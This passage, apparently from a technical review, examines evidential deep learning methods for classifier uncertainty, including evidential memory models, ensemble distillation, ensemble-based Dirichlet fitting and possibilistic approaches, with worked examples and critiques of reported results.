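In the classifier, an encoder network turns the image into a vector v of K numbers, one per class. The memory has R cells, each also holding K numbers. Whenever the model reads the memory, it first adds Gaussian noise with variance 0.1 to every number in it. A small network then converts each noisy cell into a key, and the dot product of the key with v measures the cell's relevance to the image. A softmax over the cells turns these scores into attention weights that sum to one. The memory reading, a, is the weighted average of the cells.

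The exponentials of the K numbers in a are the parameters of a Dirichlet prior for this image. For example, a recogniser for 1s and 7s might have one cell with contents (0.1, 0.9) and another with (0.6, 0.6). Ignoring the noise, if a crossed 7 gives the first cell a weight of 0.75, the reading is (0.225, 0.825) and the prior is Dir(1.25, 2.28), which favours 7. If a hooked stroke gives the first cell a weight of 0.1, the prior is Dir(1.73, 1.88), which is nearly balanced. Sensoy and colleagues would use the same flat prior for both images.

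A further function combines v with a to produce the Dirichlet used for prediction. In the small demonstrations in the appendix, this function adds tanh(a) to v. The training loss consists of the expected cross-entropy, the KL divergence from the predicted Dirichlet to the memory's prior, and a similar penalty on the distribution of the weights.

Training alternates between two kinds of update. Gradient descent adjusts the networks in the usual way, while the memory follows an explicit rule. A random part of each batch of training images serves as the context set, and each cell m changes to

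m ← E[ tanh( γm + (1 − γ) Σ φ · (onehot(y) + soft(v)) ) ]

The sum runs over the context images, φ is the attention weight between an image and the cell, onehot(y) is the label as a vector, and soft(v) is the softmax of the encoder's output. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old content is kept. The expectation averages over the memory noise, and the tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

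For example, suppose a cell contains (0.2, 0.6), γ = 0.5, and the only context image is a 7 with an attention weight of 0.5. If the encoder gives class probabilities of (0.6, 0.4), the image contributes 0.5 × (0.6, 1.4) = (0.3, 0.7), and the cell becomes (0.24, 0.57). If the encoder instead gives the 7 a probability of 1, the contribution is (0, 1) and the cell becomes (0.10, 0.66). Images with more even class probabilities therefore leave a more even mixture in the memory, and similar images later receive a flatter prior.

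To classify a new image, the model encodes it, reads several noisy copies of the memory, and averages the mean class probabilities of the resulting Dirichlets. The formula in the main text also averages over random weights, but the one in the appendix averages only over the memory, so the encoder has to run only once.

This design doesn't fully match the theory behind it. The variance of the memory noise is always 0.1, so it can't shrink as the training set grows. If the weights are fixed at prediction time, as in the appendix's formula, this noise is the only shared randomness in the model. The "reducible" term can then fall only if the networks become less sensitive to the noise. Kandemir and colleagues report that other variances also gave stable results in preliminary tests.

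In a small demonstration on the Iris data set, reduced to two dimensions, the memory gave strong evidence to the species that stands apart and weaker evidence to the two that overlap, as intended. A second demonstration used one input variable and two overlapping classes, with 20 examples of each. Both the evidence for the correct class and the variation between noisy readings grew with distance from the class boundary. The growing variation might help to flag an unfamiliar input, but the growing evidence makes this harder.

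### Five data sets

Kandemir and colleagues compared ETP with a Bayesian neural network (BNN), the 2018 evidential method (EDL) and their own evidential neural process (ENP). They used an LSTM, a network for sequences, on IMDB film reviews, small LeNet-style networks on images of clothing and house numbers and on CIFAR-10, and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. They ran each model ten times with different random seeds. The table compares ETP's average on each measure with the best rival's, and gives ECE and AUROC as percentages.

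| Training data | NLL: ETP | NLL: best rival | ECE: ETP | ECE: best rival | AUROC: ETP | AUROC: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.37 | 0.47 (BNN) | 3.1 | 0.8 (ENP) | 59.1 | 60.9 (BNN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.29 | 0.34 (ENP) | 2.6 | 3.7 (EDL) | 90.0 | 88.9 (ENP) |
| House numbers | 0.26 | 0.33 (ENP) | 2.6 | 4.0 (EDL) | 90.0 | 92.4 (ENP) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.46 | 0.50 (BNN, ENP) | 2.7 | 5.5 (BNN) | 82.1 | 84.1 (BNN) |
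| CIFAR-100 | 1.36 | 1.78 (BNN) | 6.6 | 5.3 (EDL) | 99.6 | 100.0 (ENP) |

ETP has the lowest NLL on all five data sets, the lowest ECE on three and the highest AUROC on one. Only the ENP has a lower ECE on the film reviews, but its error rate there is 50%, so ETP is the best calibrated of the models that learned that task.

The paper nevertheless says that ETP is the only method consistently among the top performers. This claim depends on counting a model as a top performer if its result and the best one overlap within three standard deviations. On house numbers, ETP's AUROC of 90.0% and the ENP's 92.4% both have a standard deviation of 0.4, so the two ranges only just meet at 91.2%. These standard deviations describe how much single runs vary. The average of ten runs is about three times more precise, so the 2.4-point difference is almost certainly real, as is EDL's lead in ECE on CIFAR-100.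 The table does support the claim that ETP avoids the very poor results that each rival has somewhere, such as the ENP's ECE of 39.7% on CIFAR-100 or the BNN's AUROC of 75.9% on clothing.

Some of the detection results are little help in judging any of the models. The foreign inputs for the film reviews were random words, and all four models scored between 54% and 61%, not far above chance. On CIFAR-100, three of the four scored above 97% with TinyImageNet as the foreign set, although both sets contain photographs of everyday things. Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025), in *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, tested six other models on the same pair and found AUPRs of only 73% to 80%. The measures and networks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some difference in how the images were prepared made the foreign ones easy to detect.

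On corrupted images of clothing and house numbers, ETP had the lowest ECE at all five severity levels. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it had the lowest ECE, or tied for it, at the three mildest levels, but its ECE rose from 3.6% at the mildest level to 14.1% at the most severe, probably because its confidence fell more slowly than its accuracy. EDL's ECE stayed between 9.5% and 10.4% at all five levels, so EDL was better calibrated than ETP on the most corrupted images.

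The ETP takes modestly longer to train than the other three models. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 10.8 seconds with the ETP, compared with 9.5 for the ENP, 8.6 for EDL and 8.2 for the BNN.

The experiments don't test rejection, because they set no threshold. If the scores follow bell curves, as assumed earlier, ETP's AUROC of 82.1% on CIFAR-10 means that a threshold rejecting 5% of familiar images would catch only a little over a third of the foreign ones. The experiments also don't measure any of the three variance terms separately. The detection score is the total entropy, which combines all three, so a good result can't confirm that each term measures the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure.

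### Is the memory responsible?

Kandemir and colleagues describe their baselines as versions of ETP with components removed. Removing the memory gives the ENP, removing the shared variable gives EDL, and removing the local variable as well gives the BNN. If these were the only differences, ETP's lower NLL would be evidence for the complete design.

But the models also differ in their losses. ETP trains with the expected cross-entropy and EDL with the expected squared error, which Pandey and Yu found to work much worse on CIFAR-100. EDL's error rate on that dataset was 45.2%, compared with 29.2% for ETP and 30.2% for the BNN, which also trains with cross-entropy. Much of ETP's advantage over EDL could therefore come from the loss. An evidential network with ETP's loss and a flat prior would have been a fairer comparison.

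The ENP had a different handicap because it had no context set at test time. It sets its global variable from such a set during training, but in testing it draws the variable from a fixed Gaussian centred on 1. These values may not resemble those the network was trained on, which could explain its failure on the film reviews. The comparison shows that ETP performs better without a context set, but not that it would beat a neural process that had one.

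There is also a puzzle about the loss as published. Since the tanh keeps every cell between −1 and 1, each parameter of the prior lies between 0.37 and 2.72, apart from the noise. The KL penalty has full weight, so by the formula for the fixed target, the best output for a clear image is the prior plus one unit of evidence for the correct class. With ten classes, the highest confidence this allows is

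(2.72 + 1) / (2.72 + 1 + 9 × 0.37) = 0.53

On Fashion-MNIST, however, ETP had an accuracy of 92.1% and an ECE of 2.6%, so its average confidence must have been at least 89%. A network that fully minimized the published loss could not be that confident. The experiments probably used a weaker penalty or a wider range of memory values than the equations describe, and either would affect how much the memory contributes.

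### Replications and successors

ETP has attracted little follow-up. By March 2026, Scopus listed eight citations of the paper by Kandemir and colleagues, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication on the original five data sets.

One outside group, Jung, Zhao and colleagues (2023), used ETP as a baseline in *Beyond Unimodal*, which studies classifiers that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text. They joined the features from all the sources into one vector for ETP and gave it a memory of 200 cells. They report that its robustness to noisy inputs was limited. ETP wasn't designed for this task, so the result is better evidence about joining features in this way than about the original claims.

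Jung and colleagues' criticism of the attention mechanism is more relevant. Like many neural processes, ETP measures similarity with a dot product and normalises the results with a softmax. The weights then always sum to one, so the model must retrieve something from a memory of digits even when the input is a photograph of a cat. In a demonstration with two crescent-shaped classes, they placed a point far away from both. Dot-product attention still gave a few stored examples large weights, and the prediction was overconfident.

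The model in *Beyond Unimodal* measures similarity by distance and replaces the softmax with sparsemax, a similar function that can give weights of exactly zero. An ablation in the paper's appendix uses corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 as the model's different inputs. Switching from the dot product and softmax to distance and sparsemax cut the ECE from 13.0% to 1.1% and raised accuracy from 68.8% to 74.9%. The AUROC for detecting house numbers rose only from 84.9% to 87.2%, and for CIFAR-100 from 77.5% to 78.6%. Calibration improved far more than detection, even though overconfidence on distant inputs had motivated the change.

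The same appendix compares rules for updating the memory. Jung and colleagues store actual training examples and, after each batch, replace the one that receives the least attention with the one that is hardest for the model to classify. This gave an ECE of 1.1%, compared with 7.3% when the oldest example is always replaced, at almost the same accuracy. The update rule evidently has a large effect on calibration, but Kandemir and colleagues tested only one.

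Other work has used parts of this design for different problems. Pandey and Yu's *Evidential Conditional Neural Processes* (2022) combines evidential learning with conditional neural processes for few-shot learning. Each task comes with a handful of labelled examples that serve as the context set, so the model needs no memory to replace it. In *Continual Learning of Multi-modal Dynamics with External Memory* (2022), Akgül, Unal and Kandemir, who also co-authored the ETP paper, used an external memory to store descriptions of the kinds of motion a model had already encountered, so that it could learn new ones without forgetting the old.

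The distance-informed neural process of Venkataramanan and Denzler comes closest to a further test of the main hypothesis. It has a global random variable and a local one for each input, but the local one is a Gaussian feature vector rather than a set of class probabilities. A penalty against feature collapse keeps the encoder from distorting distances. On CIFAR-10, the model without this penalty had an ECE of 4.2%, worse than the 3.2% of an ordinary network and the 2.5% of a neural process with only the global variable. With the penalty, its ECE fell to 1.1%, and its AUPR for detecting CIFAR-100 images rose from 87.9% to 90.6%.

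In that model, having both kinds of randomness wasn't enough for good calibration, and the improvement came from features that preserve distances. The attention mechanism still has the weakness that Jung and colleagues identified. Venkataramanan and Denzler say the attention weights approach zero for an input far from the context set, but their formula divides the weights by their sum, so they always add up to one.

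## Adding uncertainty about the network through ensembles and distillation

Shen and colleagues attribute the fixed target to the use of a single set of weights, which does not represent the other networks that the same data could have produced. They propose training an ensemble of many networks, then training an evidential network to reproduce the spread of the ensemble's predictions.

### What the disagreement refers to

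Training a network involves chance, for instance in its starting weights. If we train 100 networks and show each of them the crossed 7, we get 100 points on the simplex. The spread of these points doesn't depend on the evidential network, so we can use it to check whether the Dirichlet that network outputs is right, whereas a target set by λ provides no such check.

The spread counts as epistemic uncertainty only if the networks come to agree on familiar images as the training set grows, while still disagreeing on foreign ones. Shen and colleagues state this as an assumption about the training procedure, and it can fail. Logistic regression with a small penalty on its weights has a single best solution, so every starting point leads to the same predictions, even with only ten training examples. The work on epistemic collapse found that large networks can also agree too much. All 100 digit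 recognisers could call the cat a 2, and their agreement would hide the error.

### Fitting one Dirichlet to many predictions

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate others, the teachers. Each teacher j gives a probability vector π_ij for each training image x_i. The student outputs Dirichlet parameters α(x_i), and training minimises

−Σ_i Σ_j log Dir(π_ij; α(x_i))

This is maximum likelihood with probability vectors as the data, so the objection of Bengs and colleagues to learning from single labels doesn't apply.

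Suppose five teachers give the crossed 7 probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 of being a 7, with 1 as the only other class. The best-fitting Dirichlet has α = 2.8 for the 1 and 6.6 for the 7, so S is 9.4. A narrower distribution would put too little density on 0.5 and 0.9, and a wider one would put too much where there are no predictions. If the teachers instead gave 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72, the mean would barely change but S would rise to about 1,050. The width of the Dirichlet now comes from how much the teachers disagree instead of from a training penalty.

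The teachers' probabilities often lie close to 0 or 1, which makes the fit difficult. Shen and colleagues therefore begin distillation at a temperature of 5 and lower it gradually to 1. Dividing the logits by 5 turns a two-class probability of 0.99 into 0.71, so the student starts with softer targets.

The formula covers only training images, so the student isn't trained on the teachers' predictions for foreign images, such as cats. If its Dirichlet widens for those images, it does so by extrapolation, as in the older methods. The teachers may also agree more on training images than on new images of the same kind, because they have already fitted the training labels.

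### Random weights, random dropout or random data

The three distillation methods differ in how they make the teachers vary. EnD² (ensemble distribution distillation) trains networks on the same data from different random starts. S2D (self-distribution distillation) trains one network and runs it repeatedly with random units switched off (dropout). Bootstrap-Distill trains each teacher on a different random subset of the data. Shen and colleagues, who introduced Bootstrap-Distill, used 100 teachers for it and for EnD², and 100 dropout passes for S2D.

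S2D takes the least compute, but its spread depends on a dropout rate the researcher chooses and is not guaranteed to vanish as data accumulate. EnD² captures the effect of random initialization, which may have little to do with how many crossed sevens the training set contains. Bootstrap-Distill varies the data directly, so it comes closest to the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, which requires fresh training sets. Each of its subsets also leaves out a fifth of the images, which reduces the problem of teachers having already been trained on every label.

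However, the subsets make the spread too small because each contains 80% of the training images, drawn without replacement, so any two overlap heavily. For a classifier that only counted labels, the standard deviation across such subsets would be half that across fresh training sets. With 100 examples of the 70/30 stroke, it would be 0.023 instead of 0.046, and the matching Dirichlet would have a strength of about 400. Random starting weights could make up some of the difference, but only by accident. The classical bootstrap, which draws as many images as the original set holds and allows repeats, would avoid this particular error.

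### The comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-10, distillation made little difference to out-of-domain detection. With differential entropy as the score, the average AUROC over the four out-of-domain datasets was 94.5% for Bootstrap-Distill, 93.6% for EnD² and about 91% for S2D. Belief matching, which needs no teachers, reached 94.1%.

The difference was much larger on CIFAR-100. The table gives the AUROC in per cent with the same score.

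| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 68.5 | 74.2 | 70.2 | 58.6 |
| Sensoy and colleagues (2018) | 68.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 49.9 |
| Fisher-EDL | 71.5 | 69.6 | 75.4 | 53.6 |
| PostNet | 79.4 | 74.7 | 72.0 | 55.5 |
| Reverse prior network | 74.3 | 73.7 | 63.1 | 68.9 |
| EnD² | 82.0 | 85.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

Shen and colleagues report a clear advantage for Bootstrap-Distill here as well, but not for S2D. With mutual information as the score, S2D's AUROC on corrupted images was 31.6%, so it usually gave the clean image higher uncertainty than the corrupted one.

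Selective classification depends on whether uncertainty separates wrong predictions from correct ones. The next table shows each network's accuracy and its AUROC for detecting errors using the highest class probability.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 88.7 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Sensoy and colleagues (2018) | 89.9 | 89.7 | 62.9 | 84.9 |
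| Fisher-EDL | 88.2 | 90.4 | 55.9 | 86.1 |
| EnD² | 89.4 | 89.6 | 65.0 | 85.3 |
| S2D | 89.1 | 89.3 | 61.0 | 84.4 |
| Bootstrap-Distill | 89.4 | 90.2 | 65.4 | 85.7 |

Fisher-EDL ranks errors best on both data sets, so Shen and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that distillation has a clear advantage on this task too. If errors on CIFAR-100 are ranked by entropy instead of the highest probability, Bootstrap-Distill falls to 83.2%, below the 84.5% of the 2018 method. Distillation does improve accuracy on CIFAR-100, so a system that rejects some images would start with fewer errors to catch. The comparison also leaves out the undistilled ensembles, so it can't show how much the student loses.

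The strongest result is that the average epistemic uncertainty of Bootstrap-Distill fell steadily towards zero as the training set grew, while that of the older evidential methods stayed nearly constant. This answers the objection that no amount of data changes the reported uncertainty. The result doesn't establish that the uncertainty has the right size at any given point, and Shen and colleagues leave to later work a proof that the uncertainty vanishes for neural networks.

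Distillation moves the extra computation from prediction to training. The student needs one forward pass per image, but training it requires first training the 100 teachers. For CIFAR-100, the teachers' predictions on 40,000 training images come to 400 million probabilities. A smaller ensemble takes less computation, but detection improved as the number of teachers rose from 5 to 100, particularly on CIFAR-100.

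### A Dirichlet straight from the ensemble

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, keep the ensemble instead of distilling it into a student network. Part of their motivation is that evidential training can collapse. In one CIFAR-100 run that did not increase the KL penalty gradually, accuracy fell to 1% while the average S grew to about ten million. Yet the collapsed run's ECE was only 0.25%, compared with 7.5% for a run that trained properly.

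For each image, they compute the mean m_k and variance v_k of the ensemble's probabilities for class k. The variance formula for a Dirichlet then gives an estimate of its strength:

S_k = m_k(1 − m_k) / v_k − 1

In the example with five scattered predictions, the mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.025, so S = 0.21/0.025 − 1 = 7.4. Multiplying the means by S gives α = 2.2 for the 1 and 5.2 for the 7. This method of moments needs no iteration. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki tried refining the result by maximum likelihood, but on CIFAR-100 this raised the NLL and made the predictions underconfident, so they dropped it.

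With more than two classes, each class gives its own estimate of S, and the method averages all the finite, positive ones, so an irrelevant class can dominate the average. Suppose the same five networks also give the digit 4 probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003, 0.0002 and 0.0002. That class gives an S of about 40,000, which raises the average to about 13,300. The Dirichlet would then be tightly concentrated around a 70/30 split, even though the networks plainly disagree about that split. Weighting the classes by their mean probabilities would reduce this problem.

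The main test used DermaMNIST, a set of 10,015 images of skin conditions in seven classes. The system rejected images whose total Dirichlet variance exceeded a threshold. The researchers set this threshold on separate data so that about 10% of the system's answers on the remaining images would be wrong. They compared 50 ordinary networks with two single evidential networks, one trained with the expected cross-entropy and the other with squared error and exponential evidence.

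| Model | Accuracy, all images | NLL, all images | Share answered | Accuracy, answered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy | 76.0% | 1.71 | 63.3% | 91.3% |
| Evidential, exponential | 75.1% | 0.72 | 55.8% | 91.4% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 79.7% | 0.56 | 70.0% | 89.9% |

The ensemble gave about 630 correct answers on 1,002 test images, compared with 579 and 511 for the two evidential networks. The comparison slightly favors the ensemble, because both evidential networks made fewer errors than the target allowed and could have answered on more images.

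Most of this gain does not require a Dirichlet. The mean of the fitted Dirichlet equals the ensemble's average prediction, so the accuracy and NLL on all images are those of an ordinary ensemble. Only the decision to reject uses S, and a fair test would compare rejection by S with rejection by the entropy of the average prediction. In a related test on a medical data set, the share of images that a single network could classify at a 10% error rate ranged from 56.4% to 69.3% across 50 separately trained networks, so averaging at least avoids the risk of relying on one of the worse ones.

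The method does not depend on λ because the width comes from measured disagreement among the networks. However, it needs 50 forward passes per image, which evidential learning was meant to avoid. The 50 networks may also agree more than independently trained ones would, because they all start from the same pretrained weights except in the output layer. The experiments include no out-of-domain images.

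### Keeping one network and renaming its uncertainty

*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* responds to the same criticism without adding uncertainty about the weights. It accepts that evidential uncertainty doesn't vanish with more data and argues that it measures distributional uncertainty instead. Its method, GEDL, changes three parts of the 2018 design.

The first change lets the prior weight W depend on the total evidence E:

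W = (K + C·K·E) / (1 + K·E)

With no evidence, W equals K and the Dirichlet is flat. As evidence grows, W approaches the constant C. For example, with ten classes, C = 2 and ten units of evidence all for one class, W is 2.08 and the favoured class has a mean probability of 0.85, compared with 0.55 in the standard design. The flat prior therefore dilutes confidence much less, while an image without evidence still gets a vacuity of 1.

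GEDL also applies the KL penalty to the whole Dirichlet, including the true class, as the Bayesian derivation requires. Finally, it computes the penalty's weight from the network's own output, by summing the average Dirichlet strengths over all epochs so far and dividing by a constant. If the average strength stayed at 100, the weight after 100 epochs would be ten times what it was after 10, and the target evidence would be a tenth as large. The paper likens this to controlling an effective sample size, but the weight depends on the number of epochs and the network's outputs, not the number of labels, so the amount of evidence still depends on choices unrelated to how much data supports the prediction.

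On CIFAR-10, GEDL used vacuity to separate house numbers from familiar images with an AUPR of 92.6%, compared with 85.0% for R-EDL. Against CIFAR-100 images, it scored 85.4%, below R-EDL's 87.7%. GEDL's scores had standard deviations of 6.0 and 5.1 points across runs, so neither difference is reliable. Both methods had an accuracy of about 90%. The figures for the other methods come from their original papers or released models, which may have been trained differently.

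To support the new interpretation, the paper shows that vacuity closely follows mutual information and variance, whereas ensemble disagreement behaves differently on corrupted images. But the first result follows from the formulas. For large S, mutual information is approximately (K − 1)/(2S), so it must change with vacuity regardless of what the network has learned. The ensemble result supports the critics as much as the paper, because it shows that S doesn't track uncertainty about the network.

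### Possibility in place of probability

*Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) defines uncertainty about the network without training an ensemble. It uses possibility theory, in which the largest possibility must be 1 but the possibilities needn't sum to 1. Someone who knows nothing about a coin gives both heads and tails a possibility of 1, meaning that neither can be excluded.

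The possibility of a setting of the weights is its likelihood on the training data divided by the likelihood of the best setting. A prediction for an image has the same possibility as the best-fitting weights that produce it. For example, if the best weights that give the crossed 7 a 30% chance of being a 7 have half the maximum likelihood, that prediction has a possibility of 0.5. For an image of a cat, a flexible network could probably give any prediction without fitting the digits worse, so every prediction would have a possibility of 1. This definition depends on the data and the family of networks, but not on λ or on which networks a training procedure finds.

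Nobody can search all the weights of a large network, so Ni and colleagues assume that it is flexible enough to fit the training data freely. Its prediction for one training image can then change without affecting its predictions for the others. The possibility of a probability vector π for that image therefore depends only on the image's own label, and equals π_y, the probability π gives the correct class. The network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet possibility function, which is a Dirichlet rescaled to have a maximum of 1. Training reduces the largest log ratio between this function and π_y.

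The loss in their published code is equivalent to

G(S) − G(α_y), where G(x) = x log x − (x − 1) log(x − 1)

plus λ times the sum of the squared parameters of the wrong classes. The first part is very close to the expected cross-entropy of 2018, ψ(S) − ψ(α_y). For the earlier ten-class example, both losses are 0.20 when the network is confident and right. When it is confident and wrong, the new loss is 4.90 and the old one 4.48. A different theory of uncertainty has led back to almost the same training signal.

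The simplification that treats each image alone has the same problems as before. For a clear image, the loss keeps falling as evidence for the true class grows, so there is no best amount of evidence. For the 70/30 stroke with λ = 0.001, the best parameters are about 7.7 and 3.6, however many such strokes the training set contains. The original definition would have distinguished 100 labels of the same stroke from one label, because 100 labels restrict the plausible predictions far more.

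Ni and colleagues report results that match or beat other single-network methods on standard and fine-grained classification, data with many rare classes, detection of distribution shift, and language models. For foreign images, though, the training differs from the theory. By definition, these images should get parameters of zero, which represent total ignorance, but the code adds 1 to every parameter and no term in the loss concerns images outside the training set. And if the flexibility assumption held exactly, every prediction would be as possible for an ordinary unlabelled 7 as for a cat, so any difference between the two must come from how the network generalises.
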